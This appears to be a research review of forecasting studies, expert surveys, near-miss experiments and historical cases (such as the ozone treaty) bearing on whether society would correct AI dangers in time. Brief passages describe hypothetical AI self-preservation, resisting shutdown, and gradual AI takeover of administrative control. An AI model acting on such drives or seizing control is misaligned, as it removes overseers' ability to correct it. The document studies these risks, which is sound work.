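The concerned group's median forecast would be 9% if there were a six-month pause, compared with 21.8% without one. Rosenberg and colleagues explain that participants could have imagined a pause added to an otherwise unchanged world, or could have asked what kind of world would agree to a pause. Judging by their written reasons, most did the latter, so the difference of nearly 13 percentage points is not an estimate of how much a pause would reduce the risk.

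An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose governments are equally likely to be good or bad at handling AI, and the risk is 10% if they are good and 30% if they are bad, which makes it 20% overall. Good governments agree to a pause 9% of the time and bad ones 1% of the time, but the pause has no effect on the risk. If a pause happens, there is a 90% chance that the governments are good, so the risk is 12%. If no pause happens, the risk is about 20.4%. The pause appears to cut the risk by more than eight points only because good governments are more likely to agree to one.

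The opposite mistake is also possible, because governments might pass strict rules in response to alarming AI behavior, which would make the rules look useless or harmful even if they helped. The testing requirement may be such a case. A forecaster could think that testing would save many lives and still leave their estimate at 21%, because they would also infer that a government requiring it had seen something frightening.

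The broader reading is useful for the question of course-correction, though, because it shows how much people would learn from seeing society act. An enforced international pause would be about the clearest demonstration that governments can cooperate against AI risk, and it would more than halve the concerned group's median estimate. Their pessimism about society therefore seems to raise their estimates. The skeptics, who thought a pause only 3% likely, would lower their estimate from 0.10% to 0.09%.

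But 9% is still a hundred times 0.09%. If that gap remains after such a clear demonstration, most of the disagreement, on a logarithmic scale, must be about something else, or about whether the kinds of response governments can agree on would work.

Each group's most informative question was about whether people who reason as it does would change their minds, not about rules or disasters. For the concerned group, among questions resolving by 2030, it was whether at least three of the five alignment researchers would halve their estimates. If they did, the group's median would be 6%, and otherwise 32.4%. The skeptics' median would be 0.10% either way. For the skeptics, the most informative question was whether the median superforecaster in 2030 would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. If so, the skeptics' median would be 1%, and otherwise 0.02%.

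The concerned group's median would fall to 2%, lower than after a pause, if experts chosen by the group accepted a theoretical solution to alignment. War between major powers would raise it to 40%, perhaps because war would make cooperation on AI much harder. The skeptics' median would not change in response to the theoretical solution, and war would raise it only to 0.20%.

The ranking of questions is not very reliable, especially for skeptics. When Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly resampled the 11 skeptics' answers, most of the ranking looked like noise. They also asked about each event separately, so the study can't show how much a long series of failures by society would change a skeptic's mind. Someone might worry little about a weak treaty, a useless law or one AI disaster alone, but become much more worried after seeing all three. The researchers estimate that the answer to any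 single question about the years to 2030 would explain only about 5–10% of the disagreement.

### When AI takes control without killing anyone

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a related study called AI Conditional Trees. Rosenberg and colleagues describe it as an attempt to build the most informative possible tree of conditional probabilities from AI experts' forecasts. For each branch, the experts assume that some event has happened and estimate what would follow.

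One of these events was a warning shot involving "administrative disempowerment", in which people lose administrative control to AI, which can happen without any deaths or destruction. The experts did not expect this warning shot to reduce the risk of existential catastrophe, whereas the concerned group's hour-long answers suggested that escalating disasters would. Many of the same people took part in both studies, so a difference in general outlook is unlikely to explain the contrast.

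Avital Morris, one of the institute's researchers, suggested that the result could easily be due to chance, because only four to six experts gave forecasts for each point on the tree. Morris also suggested that the experts might have thought this kind of event would not provoke the reaction needed to reduce the risk, or that it would be unusually hard to recover from.

Morris's last two suggestions are consistent with how the events differ. A disaster that kills 100,000 people is impossible to overlook and leaves governments able to respond. A gradual loss of control, like the one Christiano described, might alarm nobody until AI already controlled some of the offices people would need to stop it. Someone could therefore trust society to respond to deaths and still doubt that it would respond to a loss of control. The 2023 study could not detect this distinction because its questions about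 warning shots covered only deaths and economic damage.

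## Surveys of AI experts and analysis of their public arguments

The 2023 study had so few participants that one person could move a group's median. Larger surveys avoid this problem but give participants less room to explain their answers. None of the surveys described here asked experts how likely society is to notice a catastrophic AI danger and fix it in time, so readers can only infer experts' views on this from their answers to related questions. One team asked how much the risk would fall if governments and companies made an effort. Others asked when a government would restrict an AI model, whether people could switch off a misbehaving AI, or which institutions experts trusted.

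### Expecting accidents and expecting restrictions

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and technologists that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025. The panel also includes about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Its economists and policy researchers are useful for this question because technical knowledge of AI doesn't help much in predicting what legislatures will do. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both experts and superforecasters on the panel raised their expectations of AI's impact in only nine months.

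In May and June 2026 the institute surveyed the panel about disasters for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did at least $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public 35%. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were much less worried than experts about extinction, but those on this panel thought such an event slightly more likely than the experts did.

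Someone could hold both views because they trust society to learn from small disasters, or because they think killing everyone is too hard. Not every accident would be a useful warning. Forecasters most often expected cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, but if a faulty AI signalling system derailed a train, people would learn little from it about AI systems that resist human control.

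The institute also asked for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100, under different assumptions about progress by 2030. AI is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, but matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work in the rapid one. The median expert put the risk at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. This fivefold difference is nearly as large as the gap between AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, which asked about almost the same event. Disagreement about the speed of progress could therefore produce most of such a gap, even among people with the same view of society. However, the tournament's superforecasters were still fairly unworried when they assumed early transformative AI.

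In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk by leaving policy and society less time to adapt. Some expected warning events to bring protective rules before a catastrophe could kill 10% of humanity, while others were less confident. The forecasters discussed whether society would fix AI dangers in time but did not give a probability for it.

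Rapid progress might also weaken the governments that would have to respond. In that scenario, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. An authoritarian government could still restrict AI, but journalists, courts and voters would have less power to make it do so.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both saw a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. This match suggests that superforecasters aren't less worried because they expect governments to act sooner. However, the question is a poor measure of whether forecasters expect society to fix AI dangers in time. Some expected a late restriction because they thought companies would voluntarily hold back dangerous models, which would also address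 the danger. The question also excluded restrictions on models that were already available. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but the institute couldn't count this because Anthropic had already released them.

### How much a response would help

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) came closer to asking about course-correction in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The study began in September 2025 with 272 experts on AI risk, and 214 completed all three rounds.

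The experts estimated the chance of catastrophe over the next five years from each of 24 risks, in two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to address the risks. The table gives the average estimates for five of the risks. The last column was calculated for this report from the study's rounded figures.

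| Source of catastrophe | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| AI misalignment | 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

On average, these experts expected that a sensible effort would remove about half of the risk, which corresponds to a *c* of roughly 40% to 60% in the formula *D* × (1 − *c*). The 2022 superforecasters would have needed a *c* of about 94% to reach their low estimate through correction alone.

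The comparison is rough. "Business as usual" already includes whatever companies and governments do now, so the table shows only the effect of doing more. Pragmatic, cost-effective measures also seem to exclude drastic ones, such as a worldwide ban after a disaster. Saeri and colleagues counted a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to democracy as a catastrophe. Many such events would be warning shots for something worse, and society could fail to prevent them but still prevent extinction.

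Saeri and colleagues measured how much experts think mitigations would help, but did not ask how likely anyone was to adopt them. They also did not ask whether mitigations were feasible or which ones would work, and each expert may have imagined a different set of policies. An expert who agreed with the averages for dangerous capabilities and saw an even chance of adoption would put the risk at about 17%, while one who was certain of adoption would put it at 12%.

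Selection probably raised the Delphi study's estimates. Of the 826 invitees whose replies the team could track, only 163 (20%) completed the survey. Other participants nominated themselves through a public form. Participants rated only the risks they considered themselves expert in, which may be the ones that worry them most. Multiplying the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's medians gives about a 15% chance, by 2031, of an AI event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The Delphi experts gave a higher probability to a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, even though their threshold for deaths was a million. The difference may come partly from the Delphi study counting harms such as the collapse of democracy, and partly from it using averages, which a few very high answers can raise.

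### Tools that people can switch off

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) reports a survey of AI experts about the beliefs behind their worry or lack of it. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. About 10% replied, giving a sample of 111.

Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that warnings of catastrophe were overstated, and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and wanted researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously.

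The statement about turning AIs off is the most relevant to course-correction, and 35% of respondents agreed with it. But people could disagree with it because they think an AI would resist, or because they think its owners would refuse to switch off something profitable. The answers don't show whether the disagreement comes from beliefs about AI or about society.

Many respondents didn't know the terms safety researchers use. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Another 63% had never heard the term or knew only the name. (Field's abstract gives the 21% as the share who had heard of it, but the detailed results show it measures closer familiarity.) Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI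 systems more capable than humans, only 15% thought we could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of everyone else.

Field suggests that some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than rejection of it. However, the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Some of that correlation may also arise because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four short texts, three warning about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. None clearly changed their opinions. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that skeptics merely haven't heard the arguments.

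The survey is also too small to support many conclusions about safety researchers as a group. Every average Field reports for them is a multiple of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them answered those questions.

Small changes in wording made a large difference to the answers. 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements. These respondents may think the danger is real but smaller than the strongest warnings suggest, so it would be accurate to describe them as either worried or skeptical.

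### What people argue on a podcast

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) looks for the sources of experts' disagreement in episodes 1 to 493 of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews with AI researchers and executives, among others. The study used language models to extract each guest's conclusions about AI risk and the premises behind them, stated or unstated. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral.

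The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments in pairs, even if the two guests had never met. The models looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the two guests settled all their others. Causal claims, about what leads to what, made up 40% of the root disagreements but only 29% of the premises. Forecasts made up 26% of the root disagreements and 11% of the premises. Claims about current or past facts made up only 19% of the root disagreements but 39% of the premises, and value judgements made up only 11% of the root disagreements. So optimists and pessimists mostly agreed about what AI can do today and that extinction would be bad, but disagreed about what would happen next and why.

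In one of these pairs, the disagreement was almost entirely about course-correction. LeCun argued on the podcast that personal AI assistants would block manipulative AI systems much as a spam filter blocks junk mail, and that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who considers advanced AI uncontrollable, compared permanent AI safety to a perpetual motion machine and said that an existential disaster gives no second chance. Koçak and colleagues identify three root disagreements between them:

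- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up;
- whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from a serious failure;
- whether the history of countermeasures applies to dangers that allow no recovery.

Other guests often disagreed about AI itself. The main pessimistic argument, made by 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that left no place for humans. The corresponding optimistic arguments were that there is no credible path to superintelligence soon (10 speakers) and that designed machines lack the drives that evolution gave animals. Another common pessimistic argument, that technology would outpace human oversight, concerns society's response. But the 40% figure doesn't measure how often society's response came up, because causal claims include both "regulation will slow deployment" and "intelligence produces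 a drive for power."

In Koçak and colleagues' reading of the debate about existential risk, optimists tend to treat AI as a product whose makers can anticipate and control its behaviour, while pessimists treat it as a process whose failures people can't foresee. They connect this difference with "the classic bounds of human rationality", the limits on how much people can know, attend to and work out when they make decisions. This is their interpretation, not something they measured. If people can't foresee how an AI will fail, precautions are likely to miss the problem, but people might still learn from the first failure. Someone as pessimistic as Yampolskiy must also believe that people will not learn in time, or that the first failure will leave no chance to learn from it.

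Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they did not check the later step, which used the models to find disagreements between pairs of guests. One host chose all the guests, and what they say to an audience may not be what convinced them.

### A likely danger and the biggest worry

For several years the best-known figure for expert opinion came from AI Impacts. In October 2023 the group invited roughly 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues to take a survey, and 2,778 (about 14%) took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that half of the respondents put the probability of human extinction, or of similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5% or more. Similar AI Impacts surveys in 2016 and 2022 covered only two of the six venues, but in 2023 respondents from those two venues held much the same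 opinions as the full sample.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey. He had read the questions, and many seemed to him to assume the outlook of people who fear extinction. If other skeptics declined for the same reason, the survey would overstate how worried researchers are.

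O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, tried to avoid this problem by asking an open-ended question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers and received 4,260 usable responses, 4.3% of the number invited. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey.

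Only about 3% of researchers named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. This is consistent with the AI Impacts survey, because a researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction and a 60% chance of mass unemployment might well name unemployment. The low share shows that extinction is rarely a researcher's main worry, but it doesn't show that researchers think extinction is impossible or expect society to prevent it.

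More respondents worried about the people who would have to fix the dangers. Regulation, concentration of power, the profit motive, irresponsibility and technology companies each made up 2% to 4% of answers. Together they come to at most 16%, since one answer could fall into several categories. Not all of these answers express doubt that society will act, because the regulation category included people who feared too much regulation.

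None of these later surveys directly replaces the one from AI Impacts. They asked different people about different outcomes, so comparing their figures with the 5% can't show whether researchers have become more worried. In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for newer surveys with similar results, but the only examples in the question itself were older ones.

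### Whom the experts trust

If confidence in society lowers people's estimates of AI risk, those who trust companies and governments should tend to give lower estimates. The most detailed expert data on trust comes from a survey of machine learning researchers in September and October 2019, which Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues report in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Of 3,030 researchers, 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. They rated how much they would trust various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public's best interests, from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal).

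Researchers' trust scores were above 2 for scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations, 1.98 for the European Union and 1.74 for the United Nations. They gave moderate scores to most Western technology companies, including OpenAI and Google, and lower scores to Facebook and the US and Chinese governments. Researchers working in the United States gave the US military 0.73, compared with 1.56 from the American public. Zhang and colleagues point out that the researchers most trusted the organisations with the least power over AI. A researcher could therefore trust some institutions and still expect society to respond badly to AI dangers.

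Trust in this sense is also mainly about good intentions. Someone might trust the United Nations to act for everyone's benefit but expect it to take ten years.

The same 2019 survey included a question on how human-level AI would affect humanity in the long run. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that 373 people answered it, including some who had also taken part in the 2016 survey. It should be possible to test whether researchers who trusted institutions more also expected better outcomes, but the two sets of results appeared in separate papers, and there seems to be no published correlation between them. Each researcher rated only five organisations, chosen at random, so a correlation for any one organisation would be imprecise. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show which belief came first, because people who think AI is harmless also have less reason to distrust the companies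 that build it.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides more recent data on the general public, using 14,239 observations to examine what predicts people's preferences about AI regulation. Perceiving a high risk from AI had a clear effect, but trust in government did not. Because the analysis treats risk and trust as separate influences, it doesn't show whether people who distrust their government see more danger. Wanting regulation is also different from expecting it. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a Pew survey of 1,013 AI experts, which found that experts and the public both wanted more regulation.

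### What to ask next

A better survey would ask each expert for both *D*, the danger without correction, and *c*, the chance that correction works. If *r* is the person's overall risk estimate, then log *r* = log *D* + log(1 − *c*). Across a large sample, the share of the disagreement that comes from beliefs about correction would be

Cov(log(1 − *c*), log *r*) / Var(log *r*),

where Var measures how much the estimates vary and Cov how far two quantities vary together. A result near 1 would mean that experts disagree mainly about correction, and a result near 0 that they disagree mainly about the underlying danger.

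None of the surveys above collected both numbers. It would also help to ask for each number twice, once assuming slow AI progress and once assuming rapid progress, as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel already does for catastrophe. Otherwise disagreement about the speed of progress would be counted as disagreement about correction. A future survey should also ask separately whether a usable warning will come, whether people will act on it, and whether their response will work, because an expert who doubts that a warning will come may still trust governments to act on one.

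## Experiments and statistics on how people learn from near misses and disasters

Researchers have examined how people respond to warnings in studies of rocket launches, airlines, elections and hypothetical hurricanes. None of these studies concerned AI, but fixing any danger in time requires the same steps. A warning has to come, people have to interpret it correctly, and their response has to work and arrive in time. Optimists may be right about some of these steps and pessimists about others.

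### Disasters that almost happened

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but, by luck, didn't. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argued that managers learn little from near misses because they count them as successes and feel safer afterwards. In one experiment, all participants received data on past failures, and one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group took more risk.

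Relaxing a little after escaping harm can be reasonable. Suppose a homeowner thinks it equally likely that a typical storm has a 10% or a 50% chance of flooding the house, which makes the overall risk 30%. After one storm without a flood, the homeowner should lower that estimate to 24%, and after three, to 16%. But someone who already knows the odds has no reason to change their estimate after a storm without a flood.

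In *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) asked people to imagine they had just bought a home in a hurricane-prone area and say whether they would buy flood insurance. According to ASIS International's *Prior near misses make people overconfident in emergency situations* (2011), about 100 MBA students and other volunteers took part. One group heard nothing about near misses, another heard of one the year before, and a third heard of near misses in each of the past three seasons. Near misses made people overconfident, apparently because they mistook good luck for a sign that the house could withstand a storm. This is modest evidence, because each group had only about 33 people and the choice was hypothetical.

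How people think of a near miss can reverse its effect. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risk if they thought of a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions if they thought of it as one that almost happened. The same facts can support either view. If a mudslide stops at a row of trees just above a house, the owner can conclude that the trees protect the house or that the next mudslide may destroy it.

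People are more likely to interpret a near miss as worrying when it causes visible damage. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) reports a later hurricane experiment that compared people who knew nothing of earlier storms with people who had heard of a harmless near miss or of one with obvious bad consequences. Only the harmless near miss made people less likely to protect themselves. It also made them more optimistic in general, which partly explained their choices, but it didn't change their general willingness to take risks.

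The same small team ran all these experiments, and house prices provide some contrary evidence. Bakkensen, Ding and Ma cite a study of a county that had experienced a near miss. Homes in its flood zones lost 19% of their value compared with other homes in the county, so buyers seem to have become more worried. Unlike the students, these buyers were also spending their own money. The results may differ because people can easily think of a disaster that strikes their neighbours as one that almost happened to them.

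The experiments on how people interpret warnings favour the pessimists' view when an incident ends harmlessly and the optimists' view when it leaves visible damage.

### Whether companies learn before the disaster

The evidence on whether warnings come at all is better for optimists. In an article quoted in Avoision's *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2019), the near-miss researchers report that several near misses preceded each disaster and business crisis they studied, and that managers ignored or misread most of them. Hindsight probably helped the researchers find these warnings, but studying disasters is a sensible way to find out whether disasters come with warnings.

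Studying only disasters is a poor way to find out how often people heed warnings. Imagine that 100 companies have near misses, 90 fix the problem, and five of the other ten later have a disaster. A researcher who studies only those five will find that all of them ignored their warnings, even though 90% of the 100 companies responded well.

Airlines offer a fairer test because they record near misses whether or not an accident follows. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, studied US airlines when the risk had fallen to 0.003 deaths per 100 million passengers. The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016) reports that airlines improved their procedures after their own and other airlines' accidents, but learned from near misses only when the danger was obvious.

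In practice, a near miss was "obvious" if the same thing had caused an accident before. Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016) gives fires on board and ice on the wings as examples of near misses that airlines took seriously. Airlines paid less attention when a plane rolled along the runway when it should have been stationary, because this had not yet led to an accident. The researchers suggested closely examining events that the industry once thought unacceptable but had come to see often.

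Peter Madsen, one of the researchers, still thought that airlines paid more attention to near misses than any other industry. Carl Macrae's book *Close Calls*, reviewed in Downer (2017), *Book Review*, describes how people in aviation draw crucial lessons from them. So even an industry that is excellent at learning from near misses can overlook a danger that has never killed anyone. This evidence, which again concerns how people interpret warnings, supports optimists about familiar dangers and pessimists about new ones.

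Madsen and colleagues also examined anomalies on NASA's unmanned missions between 1989 and 2010. Design World reports that NASA was more likely to recognise near misses, rather than count them as successes, when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of a project. Hospital staff have to decide whether to report a near miss at all. Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Resilience vs. vulnerability*, found that radiation oncology staff did not treat or report all near misses alike.

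### Failed rockets and a statistical trap

In *Failing to learn*, Madsen and Desai (2010) examined organisations that launched rockets into orbit between 1957 and 2004. They concluded that these organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and that knowledge gained from failure faded more slowly. A failed launch is hard to hide, as University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) points out. After a failure, the builders can usually try again.

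This would be good evidence for optimists about whether responses work, but the statistical method may find learning where there is none. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists Madsen and Desai's study, and an earlier one on airline accidents, among several that used versions of this equation:

chance of failure = *a* + *b* × (earlier successes) + *c* × (earlier failures).

A negative *c* can appear even when past failures don't make the next one less likely. Suppose a company launches ten rockets, each with the same risk of failure, and the fourth and tenth fail. Among the first four launches, which had no earlier failures, the one that failed had the most earlier successes. The same is true of launches five to ten, which each had one earlier failure. This always happens, because every run of successes lasts until the next failure. The equation therefore makes past successes look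 dangerous and, because the true risk is constant, offsets this by making past failures look helpful.

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* describes a test of the method on 1,000 sets of random data with no learning in them. The results showed statistically significant "learning" in most of the sets. When the method was applied to records of American liver transplants, surgical teams also seemed to learn from deaths. But the apparent learning was about twice as large when random outcomes replaced the real ones.

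A safer method is to test whether a death in one operation makes a death in the next less likely. Among more than 111,000 transplants between 1989 and 2011, a patient's chance of dying within a day was about 0.7 percentage points higher if the previous patient had died that soon. The usual risk was just over 1%. The increase might reflect other problems at the hospital at the time rather than harm from the earlier death. The test would also miss improvements that took months. The finding doesn't refute Madsen and Desai, whose additional controls may have reduced the problem, but their result is weaker evidence than it first appears.

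People who watched organisations at work were already less hopeful about learning from failure. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* quotes Amy Edmondson, who asked executives what share of failures in their organisations truly deserved blame. They usually answered 2% to 5%, but said that people treated 70% to 90% as blameworthy. Employees who expect blame have good reason to keep quiet, so a warning may never reach anyone who could act on it. Anita Tucker and Edmondson studied hospital nursing and concluded that hospitals were not learning from the problems their nurses met every day.

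### Whom voters reward

Another difficulty for governments is that preventing a disaster may win them no votes. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in about 3,100 US counties. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences. They compared each county with itself over time, so lasting differences between counties could not produce their findings.

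If relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. That is roughly $27,000 for each additional vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes.

Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that preparedness spending saved much more than it cost. A 1% increase, or about $6.7 million, prevented about $49.4 million of damage over the next four years, a return of $7.37 on each dollar. Counting later years, the return was about $15. The standard error implies that the four-year return could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13, but even the low end is more than the dollar spent. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

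Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for why voters ignored preparedness projects. Voters ignored them even when a president started and finished them within one term, so the problem wasn't simply that the next president got the credit. The size of the project made no difference either. However, voters did reward relief payments that went directly to individuals, but not relief spending on shared needs such as clearing debris. Preventing a disaster mostly benefits everyone a little, so this finding supports pessimists about whether governments will respond adequately.

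Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't care about prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% would prioritize prevention over relief and 20% would prioritize relief. The preference for prevention held when respondents were given arguments for relief, and it held among Trump voters and people with little trust in government. A follow-up survey in 2023 gave similar results.

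Gilens and colleagues then described imaginary governors seeking re-election. Some had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, while others had refused to. Spending more on prevention gained a governor 3.3 times as much support as spending more on relief. Because it's easy to favour prevention in a survey, real votes are a useful check. Between 1990 and 2022, voters approved nine of 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness (82%), compared with 75% of similar referendums on all subjects. But 11 is a small sample, and politicians held some of these votes soon after a disaster, when voters were most likely to approve them.

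Both studies could be right. Gilens and colleagues told people whether each governor had increased spending on prevention or relief, whereas real voters may not hear about a new flood barrier until there is a flood, when relief also gets news coverage. Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research in which state legislators typically thought the public cared more about relief than preparedness. If ignorance is the main obstacle, publicity could help, and the voter study is less discouraging than it looks. The study is still a reason to doubt that governments will take precautions, since a president who prevents a disaster can show voters little evidence of it.

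### When a disaster changes the law

A large disaster at least gets politicians' attention. In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland (1997) compares the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, which he calls "focusing events". Greater damage and more news coverage usually went with more attention to the problem. This supports the optimists' view that people notice a warning, provided the event does enough damage.

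Attention doesn't guarantee a useful law. Birkland's later book, *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), separates policy change from policy learning, which requires people to use what the event taught them (Reiners 2007, *Review of Lessons of Disaster*). A government under pressure to "do something" can pass a law without learning anything. In the book's cases, which cover aviation security, the September 11 attacks, earthquakes and hurricanes, the amount of learning depended partly on the type of disaster and on which interest groups were involved. Organised advocates can have a proposal ready before the event and keep arguing for it afterwards, so their presence is a reason for optimism that the response will work. Birkland compared cases and did not run experiments, so there is no estimate of how much difference advocates make.

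Governments can also learn the wrong lesson. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told Healy and Malhotra that critics of the response to the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew had focused on failures to help the victims. The government then emphasized relief more, which did not reduce later damage in Healy and Malhotra's data.

One disaster can weaken preparations for another. Thomas Birkland partly blames the poor response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005 on the focus on terrorism after September 11, according to a summary of his research (Scholars Strategy Network, *Thomas A. Birkland*). Consistent with this, federal preparedness spending fell from $1.59 per person before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 election, excluding new grants to fire departments, most of which were related to terrorism. This supports pessimists who doubt that a response will address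 the right danger, even when governments act quickly and spend a lot.

### How long the worry lasts

Living through a disaster seems to have little lasting effect on what people want from government. Gilens and colleagues found no sign in their survey that personal experience explained support for prevention, and they cite earlier work with the same result.

House prices give a rough idea of how quickly people stop worrying about floods. After a flood in Dougherty County, Georgia, in 1994, homes on the floodplain sold at a discount, but according to research cited by Bakkensen and colleagues, the discount vanished within four to six years. In Pitt County, North Carolina, prices in risky areas fell by 6% to 20% after Hurricanes Fran and Floyd, and that discount disappeared after five or six years, although the flood risk in both counties was presumably about the same as before.

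The fact that worry fades supports pessimism about slow responses. A law that takes three and a half years, like the one in the hospital example, would come into force shortly before house buyers stopped caring about a flood. Legislators may forget more quickly or more slowly than house buyers. But a law stays in force after people stop worrying unless somebody repeals it, so a short period of alarm can have a lasting effect if a workable proposal is ready.

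## Historical warnings that led to effective action

Warnings led to lasting remedies in the four cases below, which concern the ozone layer, a drug that caused birth defects, collisions between airliners and a fault in the way computers stored dates. These cases show how long success took and what made it easier. People remember them partly because they ended fairly well, so the cases can't show how often society succeeds.

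### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap gases that don't burn, came into use in the 1930s. According to Quartz, manufacturers put them in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, break apart in sunlight and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Less ozone lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, which causes more skin cancer and cataracts and poorer harvests. Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss, so the warning was a theoretical argument, the kind that several skeptics in the 2023 study distrusted.

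The warning still helped lead the United States to ban CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, when manufacturers could switch to cheap propellants such as butane. But other uses kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was rising again. In May 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by roughly a third. A NASA satellite had recorded the same drop, but its software had flagged the low readings as possible errors. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989.

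The response took about four years if we count the American spray-can ban, and nearly fifteen if we count the treaty. The treaty took effect less than four years after the Antarctic finding. An optimist can point out how fast governments moved once the damage was visible, though a pessimist can reply that they had already lost a decade by then.

The first version of the treaty was also too weak, because it would only have halved CFC production by the end of the century. Governments tightened it in 1990 and 1992. Countries have phased out 99% of the banned substances, according to Popular Science's *Earth's ozone layer should fully recover over the next 40 years*. The Antarctic hole nevertheless kept growing until about 2000. NOAA, the US atmospheric agency, published a summary of the 2022 international assessment, which projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the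 Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 on average elsewhere. Outside the Antarctic, the evidence that ozone has started to recover is still limited.

A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, which helped. The largest, DuPont, publicly supported international limits in 1986 and later sold substitutes. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so companies gained little by moving their factories there. Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those too. NOAA's summary estimates that complying with that agreement will avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100.

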